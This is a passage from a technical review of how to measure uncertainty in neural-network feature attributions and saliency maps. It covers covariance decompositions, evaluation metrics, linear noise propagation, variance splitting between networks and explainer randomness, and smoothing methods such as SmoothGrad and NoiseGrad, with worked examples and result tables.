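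Var(aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = Cov(aᵢ, f)

These shares sum to V. In the example, both are zero because the output does not vary. A share can be negative. If a₁ has variance 1 and a₂ is always −2a₁, the shares are −1 and 2, because the first feature offsets part of the variation caused by the second.

### The covariance matrix of explanations

Bley and colleagues turned this decomposition into a method for neural networks. They compute an attribution map for each model and take the covariance matrix of the maps. They then score each feature by either its diagonal entry, which is the variance of its attribution (a saliency spread), or its row sum, which is the covariance of its attribution with the total (the Shapley share).

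They compared the scores on seven regression datasets, using an ensemble of ten networks and then ten dropout passes through one network. For the 100 test inputs with the highest prediction variance, they replaced the top-ranked features one after another with plausible values and measured the area under the curve of the remaining variance, where a smaller area is better. The table gives averages over the datasets.

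| Score | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| LRP, row sum | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Gradient times input, row sum | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied to V | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient times input applied to V | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients applied to V | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values applied to V | 0.303 | 0.438 |
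| Gradient of V | 0.482 | 0.510 |

Multiplying the gradient of V by the input gives 2xᵢ Cov(f, gᵢ), twice the covariance between the output and the feature's attribution. This ranks the features in the same order as the row sum, except for differences due to the networks' biases, which gradient times input ignores. The two methods therefore score almost the same, with 0.338 and 0.343 for the ensemble and 0.432 and 0.434 for dropout.

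The gradient of V did worst in both experiments. It describes small changes, whereas replacing a feature can change it a lot.

More surprisingly, the diagonal beat the row sum, even though the diagonal leaves out every covariance. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions between features are informative only locally and become unreliable as the test replaces more features. The choice of inputs may also favour the diagonal. The diagonal is most misleading when large attributions cancel and the prediction hardly varies, as with the two linear models, and a test on the most uncertain predictions leaves out most such cases.

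In another experiment, they gave the uncertainty a known cause. They trained five image classifiers to label faces as male or female, leaving out all pictures of people wearing glasses, and later fine-tuned copies on those pictures. They then examined the 100 test images of people with glasses whose prediction variance had fallen most. Before fine-tuning, the diagonal highlighted the glasses, and most of the later reduction was there. An experiment with hats gave similar results. Choosing these images guaranteed that the total variance would fall, but not that it would fall mostly at the glasses. This is some of the best evidence that a saliency spread can show where training data are lacking.

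A third case used the covariances between features. Ten networks predicted German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, when wind power was very high. The covariance matrix showed strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore examined demand minus renewable production and found that, over the whole month, the uncertainty was higher when this difference was low.

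The variance of the ensemble measures how much the networks disagree about the expected price, but the paper interprets it as a model of price volatility. The networks may have disagreed on some days simply because their training data from 2019 contained few similar days.

### When the saliency spread is an uncertainty attribution

Schiller and colleagues define uncertainty attribution as the diagonal of this covariance matrix. Citing Bley and colleagues, they argue that the variance of explanations can be equated with an explanation of the prediction's uncertainty if

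- the attribution method is linear in the prediction
- the attributions sum to the prediction
- the method is deterministic
- the measure of uncertainty is the variance of the predictions across sampled models.

The two linear models with opposite attributions meet all four conditions. The diagonal of their covariance matrix assigns 4 to each feature, even though their predictions have zero variance. The conditions justify using the full covariance matrix, whose entries sum to V. For the diagonal alone to sum to V, the covariances between different features must also add up to zero. They do if the attributions vary independently across models, but not if the models substitute one feature for another.

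Integrated gradients and gradient times input also don't generally meet the condition that attributions sum to the prediction. Integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′), so their covariance matrix decomposes the variance of that difference, which generally differs from V if the models disagree at the baseline x′. Gradient times input leaves out the biases, so for the functions x and x + 10 its variance is zero, while the prediction variance is 25. Schiller and colleagues use both methods in their experiments.

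### Conveyance and the other metrics

Schiller and colleagues proposed eight metrics for uncertainty attributions. Three measure conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty carries over into the attributions of the features that should be responsible for it.

The relative rank improvement measures how far a feature rises in the uncertainty ranking when it is set to an extreme value, four standard deviations above its average. The score is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank. A rise from fourth to first place scores 0.75, and a fall from first to fourth scores −3.

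The other two conveyance metrics compare the measured spread with a first-order approximation, using either cosine similarity or rank correlation. Let uⱼ be the activation of hidden unit j, and Jᵢⱼ the derivative of feature i's attribution with respect to it. Dropout at rate p removes each activation independently, so the approximate variance of the attribution is

p(1 − p) Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼuⱼ)²

This adapts a formula that *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) used for random noise in the inputs or weights. When the noise was in the last layer's weights, the paper's approximation matched the spread measured by sampling.

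The main experiment used Wine Quality, which has 11 measurements per wine, with 100 test inputs from each of five splits of the data. These are the average scores with dropout:

| Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area when replacing top features | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Agreement of repeated runs, cosine | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
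| Agreement of repeated runs, rank | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Change under small input changes | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (entropy of the map) | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Match with approximation, cosine | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
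| Match with approximation, rank | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because both use random sampling, and on most metrics they did. The complexity score helps explain the exceptions. Its maximum for 11 features is ln 11, or 2.40, which occurs when every feature has the same attribution. SHAP's score of 2.378 is almost that high, probably because sampling noise gives all features a similar spread. Nearly uniform maps have a high cosine similarity even if their rankings are unrelated, and they change little when the input changes. SHAP's good stability score therefore doesn't show that its attributions are good.

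With 11 features, random rankings would have an average rank improvement of about −0.65, not zero, because large falls count for more than large rises. SHAP's score of −0.50 is close to this. The best possible average is 0.73, so the first three methods moved the extreme feature to first place almost every time.

However, a feature can have a high score simply because its value is far from average, even if the training data contained many such values. In a linear model with dropout on its weights, the variance of a feature's attribution is proportional to xᵢ², the square of the feature's value. If xᵢ is measured from its average, increasing it from one standard deviation to four multiplies this variance by 16.

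Similarly, the match with the approximation tests whether the spread is what dropout should produce to first order, but not whether dropout reflects what the model has failed to learn. With DropConnect, the scores for LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input rose to between 0.976 and 0.994. Schiller and colleagues applied DropConnect only to the last layer, and in a regression network the gradient is linear in that layer's weights. The first-order approximation is then exact for integrated gradients and gradient times input, so their high scores were expected.

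The areas above 1 in the first row suggest that replacing the top features tended to increase the uncertainty. With the same dropout rate of 0.1, Bley and colleagues' score for LRP with the diagonal on Wine Quality was only 0.489. The two studies used different networks and chose their inputs differently. Bley and colleagues took the most uncertain inputs, for which almost any replacement may reduce the variance. Schiller and colleagues chose inputs at random, and they acknowledge that replacing features can add new uncertainty by creating inputs unlike the training data.

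On handwritten digits, repeated runs gave almost identical rankings, but the rank improvement was negative for every method, between −0.14 and −0.44. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the attributions or the metric caused the negative values. The metric's ranking of the methods also varied between images, with an average rank correlation of 0.025. Ranking the methods by their match with the approximation instead gave a correlation of about 0.8 on both datasets.

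The rank improvement and the match with the approximation were almost uncorrelated across inputs. Schiller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two capture different aspects of conveyance. On Wine Quality, a low correlation is unsurprising for the three best methods, because their rank improvement is close to its maximum for nearly every input. None of the eight metrics compares the sum of the diagonal with the prediction variance, a simple check that would show how much the omitted covariances matter.

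## Separating model uncertainty from noise in the attribution

The spread of saliency maps across sampled networks can have several sources. The networks may have learned different relationships. An explainer that samples at random also gives different maps for the same network, and tiny ripples in the function a network computes can change its gradient a great deal. The law of total variance can separate the differences between networks from the explainer's randomness. Whether a ripple counts as noise depends on what the user wants to learn from the map.

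### From uncertain weights to an uncertain map

Chiaburu and colleagues compare two ways of finding the variance of an explanation. The first perturbs the inputs or weights many times and computes a new map each time. The second uses a linear approximation and needs no sampling.

Suppose the weights ω vary around their trained values ω̄ with covariance matrix Σ, and let g(ω) be the gradient map at a fixed input. For a small deviation Δ from the trained weights,

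g(ω̄ + Δ) ≈ g(ω̄) + JΔ, where Jᵢₖ = ∂gᵢ/∂ωₖ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂ωₖ

The matrix J holds the mixed second derivatives of the output, which show how much the gradient for feature i changes when weight k changes. Since g(ω̄) is constant, all the variation comes from JΔ, and the covariance of the map is

Cov(g) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

The diagonal of this matrix is the saliency spread, expressed as a variance.

For example, let f(x) = abx with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient is ab = 6, and J = (3, 2). If a and b vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated variance is 0.01 × (9 + 4) = 0.13. The exact value for normally distributed weights is 0.1301.

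Correlations between weights can matter more than the approximation error. Suppose a has a standard deviation of 0.1 and b has one of 0.15. If they are independent, the variance of the gradient is 0.18. But the data might determine the product ab but not a and b individually, so that whenever a rises by 0.1, b falls by 0.15. The covariance between them is then −0.015, and the estimated variance of the gradient is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, even though each weight is as uncertain as before.

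Chiaburu and colleagues give every weight independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, which reduces the formula to σ²JJᵀ. This measures how sensitive a map is to a chosen amount of noise. Measuring model uncertainty requires a Σ that reflects what the training data leave undetermined. In *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025) estimate this Σ by inverting the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the training data constrain the weights, and dividing by the number of training examples. The same Σ can be used for any quantity that depends on the trained weights. They tested the method on quantities such as the power of a wind turbine, computed from a neural weather model, and got results of similar quality to an ensemble's with less computation. They did not test it on saliency maps, although input gradients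 also depend on the trained weights.

It is hard to use for saliency for two reasons. The simplest version keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which discards correlations like the one between a and b. The derivation also requires the quantity of interest to have bounded second derivatives with respect to the weights. The gradient of a ReLU network doesn't have them, because it jumps when a unit switches on or off.

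The scale of Σ can also be hard to determine. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a Laplace approximation with a diagonal Fisher matrix for a network that classifies electrical power disturbances. They multiplied the Fisher matrix by 17.5 billion so that the confidence of the sampled networks matched the confidence observed on validation data. Since the estimated variance of a map is proportional to Σ, a factor like this largely determines how large that variance is.

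### Where the linear estimate agrees with sampling

Chiaburu and colleagues tested the linear estimate on a network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars from nine features, and on one that recognises handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5, either to the input or to the weights of the last layer. They compared the total variance of the maps with the linear estimate, averaged over ten random inputs from each dataset. They tested four gradient-based methods and occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures how the output changes.

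| Explainer | Noise in the weights, both datasets | Noise in the input, cars | Noise in the input, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | agrees | both zero | plateau |
| Guided backpropagation | agrees | both zero | plateau |
| Gradient times input | agrees | agrees | plateau |
| Integrated gradients | agrees | agrees | plateau |
| Occlusion | agrees | agrees | agrees |

The design almost guaranteed the agreement for weight noise. Only the last layer's weights varied, as in Schiller and colleagues' DropConnect experiment, and noise in those weights cannot switch a ReLU unit on or off.

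Noise in earlier layers would be a harder test. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x + b), where x + b is 0.1 at the trained value of b, and b varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradient is 1 in the 84% of sampled models where the unit is on and 0 in the other 16%, so its variance is 0.13. But the linear estimate of that variance is zero, because the derivative of the gradient with respect to b is zero at the trained value.

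For noise in the input, J contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the features. In a ReLU network these are zero wherever no unit switches, which explains the zeros for the car data. Zero is correct here because the slope of a straight line is the same at every point, although Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that some explainers fail to propagate uncertainty reliably. The slope still depends on the weights, so the plain gradient can change with uncertain weights but not with small changes in the input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients respond to input noise, partly because they multiply by the input. If the slope is always 3 and the input has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.3, even though the slope is certain.

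On the digits, the variance of the gradient-based maps stayed equally high however small the noise was. This plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU activation, and they suggest that ReLU limits the maps' sensitivity to the input. A more specific possible explanation is that the images lie exactly at points where ReLU units switch on or off. For ReLU(x) at x = 0, any amount of noise gives a gradient of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is always 0.5. A digit's black background could have this effect if a filter has no bias, because the filter's input there is exactly zero.

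The linear estimates fit this explanation. Chiaburu and colleagues computed J by changing each feature slightly and dividing the resulting change in the map by the step size. Where the map jumps, this ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. They left some of the estimated lines out of their plots because the lines were too steep.

### Randomness inside the explainer

LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, also reached plateaus, but because of their own random sampling. Chen and colleagues use the law of total variance to separate this source of variation from differences between networks. For each feature,

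total variance = variance of the networks' average scores + average variance within a network

Here a network's average score is the mean over infinitely many runs of the explainer. The first term is the between-model part, and the second is the within-model part.

Running the explainer once per network gives only the total. Chen and colleagues did this for LIME, and they point out that it cannot separate the two parts. A nested design can, because it runs the explainer several times on each network. Suppose there are ten runs per network, the variance of the networks' mean scores is 0.10, and the average variance within a network is 0.20. The mean of ten runs still contains a tenth of the within-model variance, or 0.02. The between-model part is therefore

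0.10 − 0.20/10 = 0.08

The total variance of a single run is 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, so less than a third of it comes from differences between networks. Someone who ran the explainer once per network would overstate the variance between networks by a factor of 3.5.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, prove the general result that, with N independent runs per model, the variance of the means exceeds the between-model variance by the within-model variance divided by N. The runs have to be independent, and they show that Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads samples more evenly than chance would, can spoil corrections for this excess.

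They also work out how to divide a fixed number of runs among models. Without the correction, the best number of runs per model grows with the cube root of the total number of runs, and the rest of the increase goes to more models. This assumes that a new model takes no more computation than a new run. For a deep ensemble, a new model requires training another network, so it usually makes sense to use every network available and add runs for each.

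However, more runs cannot make up for having few networks. With ten networks and normally distributed means, the standard error of the 0.10 is about 0.05, so the estimate of 0.08 for the between-model part is rough. If the true between-model part is small, the corrected estimate can be negative.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* instead varies one seed at a time. Changing the explainer's seed for a fixed network measures the within-model part directly. On the Give Me Some Credit data, pairs of runs on the same transformer network disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. Changing the model's seed with a fixed explainer seed isolates the between-model part less cleanly, because the same random draws can produce different errors in different networks, and these errors look like differences between the networks. Kernel SHAP's internal sampling could also still vary, because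 the seed did not control it.

A developer can reduce the within-model part by making the explainer more repeatable, but this may make its results less accurate. SHAP fills in missing features from a set of background examples. Using cluster centres instead of randomly chosen examples made the scores vary much less between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit it also made them three to eight times as far from the scores computed with the full training set as background.

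### A ripple in the function

A plain gradient involves no sampling, so its within-model variance is zero and its entire spread counts as between-model variance. That spread may still not be meaningful, because functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10, since the derivative of the added term is 10 cos(1000x).

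Suppose training produces the functions

fₜ(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x + φₜ)

where the phase φₜ is random and differs between networks. No two of these networks ever differ by more than 0.02 in their predictions. But their slopes range from −9 to 11, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7.1. For some networks the feature appears to raise the output steeply, and for others it appears to lower it.

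Averaging the slopes over networks would eventually give the correct trend of 1, but bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take about 5,000 networks. The ripple repeats every 0.0063 units of x, so averaging each network's slope over a slightly longer distance removes most of it.

### Noise on the inputs and noise on the weights

SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

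ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ g(x + ξⱼ)

where each ξⱼ is normally distributed with standard deviation s. For the ripple, averaging over infinitely many copies multiplies the unwanted slope by exp(−(1000s)²/2). This factor is 0.61 for s = 0.001, 0.011 for s = 0.003 and 0.000004 for s = 0.005.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps. Their justification is that the gradient's small-scale fluctuations may be essentially meaningless, but they acknowledge that a noisy map could also be faithful, because pixels scattered across an image might be central to the network's decision.

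They also found that training a network on noisy images made its maps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Training with noise also helps interpretation because the map is the exact gradient of the network in use, whereas SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed version of that network.

SmoothGrad can introduce errors. If black is the lowest valid pixel value, half the noisy copies of a black pixel fall below it, in a range the network was not trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error inherent noise, estimates its share at up to 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

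*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) keeps the input fixed and perturbs the network. It multiplies each trained weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes a saliency map, and averages the maps from several perturbed networks. Bykov and colleagues increase the noise until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over guessing. For example, a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy should fall to about 86%. They found ten perturbed networks sufficient. FusionGrad combines this method with SmoothGrad, using half the usual noise for each.

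In a test on handwritten digits placed on photographs, the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lay on the digit was 0.73 for the plain gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. NoiseGrad's maps were also much more stable than SmoothGrad's when the input changed slightly. These results support using the average map, but the spread of NoiseGrad maps does not measure model uncertainty. In a linear model, NoiseGrad gives every feature the same coefficient of variation, as dropout does, regardless of the training data.

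The three methods remove different things, although *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups them together as ways of adding noise to reduce noise. Take f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) at x = 0, where the slope is 11. SmoothGrad with s = 0.005 reduces the slope to almost exactly 1. NoiseGrad leaves the average at 11, because changing the frequency of the sine wave doesn't shift the wave at x = 0. At x = 1, the same weight noise shifts the wave by many cycles, so the ripple averages out.

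Bykov and colleagues also question whether SmoothGrad works only by removing ripples. They found that the recommended noise is large enough to move images across the decision boundary, which lowers the network's accuracy considerably. SmoothGrad may therefore produce clearer maps partly because it captures the steep slopes near the boundary. If so, the map describes a neighbourhood that contains images the network classifies differently.

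### Smoothing each network before comparing them

Smoothing can be combined with the variance split to compare networks at a chosen scale:

1. Choose s from the smallest change in the input that matters for the application.
2. For each network, compute the gradient of the same output at N noisy copies of the input.
3. Average the N maps of each network, and take the variance of these averages across networks.
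4. For each feature, subtract the average variance within a network, divided by N.
5. Repeat with several values of s, and report the results next to the ordinary saliency spread.

The subtraction is necessary because smoothing turns a plain gradient into a randomised explainer. With s = 0.005 and 50 noisy copies, the slopes within one of the ripple networks have a variance of about 50, so their average has a variance of about 1. The smoothed slopes would therefore differ between networks with a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the true slope. Subtracting 50/50 = 1 from their variance leaves about zero, the correct variance at this scale.

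Reusing the same 50 noise draws for every network would make the maps reproducible but would not remove this error. The ripple's phase differs between networks, so the same draws leave a different remainder in each. The variance across networks would still be about 1 on average.

Some of the variation that smoothing removes from the comparison is ordinary curvature rather than attribution noise. If every network computed x² exactly, the slope would be 2x, and its variance across noisy copies of the input would be 4s². This variance belongs to the within-model part, but it comes from curvature on which all the networks agree.

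Smoothing can also hide disagreements that have consequences. Suppose two networks score loan applicants by a quantity x. The first network's score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.48 to 0.50, and the second's does the same as x goes from 0.50 to 0.52. At x = 0.49, their slopes are 50 and 0. After smoothing with s = 0.1, the slopes are 3.98 and 3.90, so the networks seem to agree. But the first network gives an applicant with x = 0.50 a score of 1, while the second gives the same applicant a score of 0.

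Comparing the predictions as well as the maps would reveal this case. A smaller s would also reveal it, which is a reason to report results for several values of s. No value of s is suitable for a feature that records a category, such as whether an applicant owns a home, because the values between 0 and 1 have no meaning.

In trained networks, much of the variation survives smoothing, as it did in Ye and Farnia's two ImageNet networks, so ripples are only part of the problem. The remaining variation is not necessarily model uncertainty in any useful sense. Smoothing does not remove differences over large distances, such as those between the two linear models of homeowners and tenants, even though those models agree on every possible applicant.

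### Which differences count

Once the distributions of networks and explainer runs are fixed, the split between the explainer's randomness and the differences between networks is mathematically determined. Which differences count as meaningful is partly a convention, because a user who chooses the length scale s is choosing to treat two functions as the same if they differ only in ripples much shorter than s.

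A good choice depends on the purpose of the map. A doctor who wants to know whether higher blood pressure raises a patient's predicted risk can ignore a ripple that reverses direction every few thousandths of a unit. A developer who studies adversarial attacks may need to know about it. Suppose each of the 50,176 pixels in an image adds its own ripple of 0.01 sin(1000xᵢ) to the output. An attacker could move every pixel to its nearest peak, a distance of at most 0.0032, and raise the output by about 500. The large gradients are accurate and useful to the attacker, and smoothing would remove that information.

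*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the July 2026 taxonomy, lists rapidly varying gradients as a failure of attribution and SmoothGrad as the remedy. This view fits the doctor's purpose better than the attacker's. The paper's reporting checklist is more neutral, since it includes any smoothing applied, the number of samples, the random seeds and estimates of the variance.

Another approach uses the uncertainty of the prediction instead of splitting the spread of the map. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates model uncertainty from randomness in the data and rejects explanations when model uncertainty is high. This is a sensible warning where training data are scarce, but it would not flag the ripple networks, whose predictions are almost identical, or the Gaussian process at its one observation, where the prediction is certain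 but the slope is not. The paper also measures how much an explanation changes between neighbouring inputs. That test would detect the ripple within a single network, but not a disagreement between networks whose slopes are constant.

According to the taxonomy, a principled framework for the uncertainty of explanations is still an open problem. This includes whether an attribution should be a probability distribution and, if so, what the distribution of each feature's score should mean. Chen and colleagues answer the first question precisely by defining the explanation distribution as the distribution of maps obtained by sampling networks and, where necessary, runs of the explainer. They also separate the error of using a finite number of samples, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, from the error of sampling from an approximate posterior, which doesn't.

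Chen and colleagues' definition does not settle what the distribution means. They prove that the range from a feature's lowest to highest score among S sampled maps contains its score in the next map with a probability of at least (S − 1)/(S + 1), which is 67% for an ensemble of five and 90% for 20 dropout passes. This guarantee holds whenever the order of the samples carries no information, but they note that it does not show whether the range contains an ideal explanation. It also holds for the ripple networks, where a range from about −9 to 11 would contain the next network's slope even though the trend in every network is 1.
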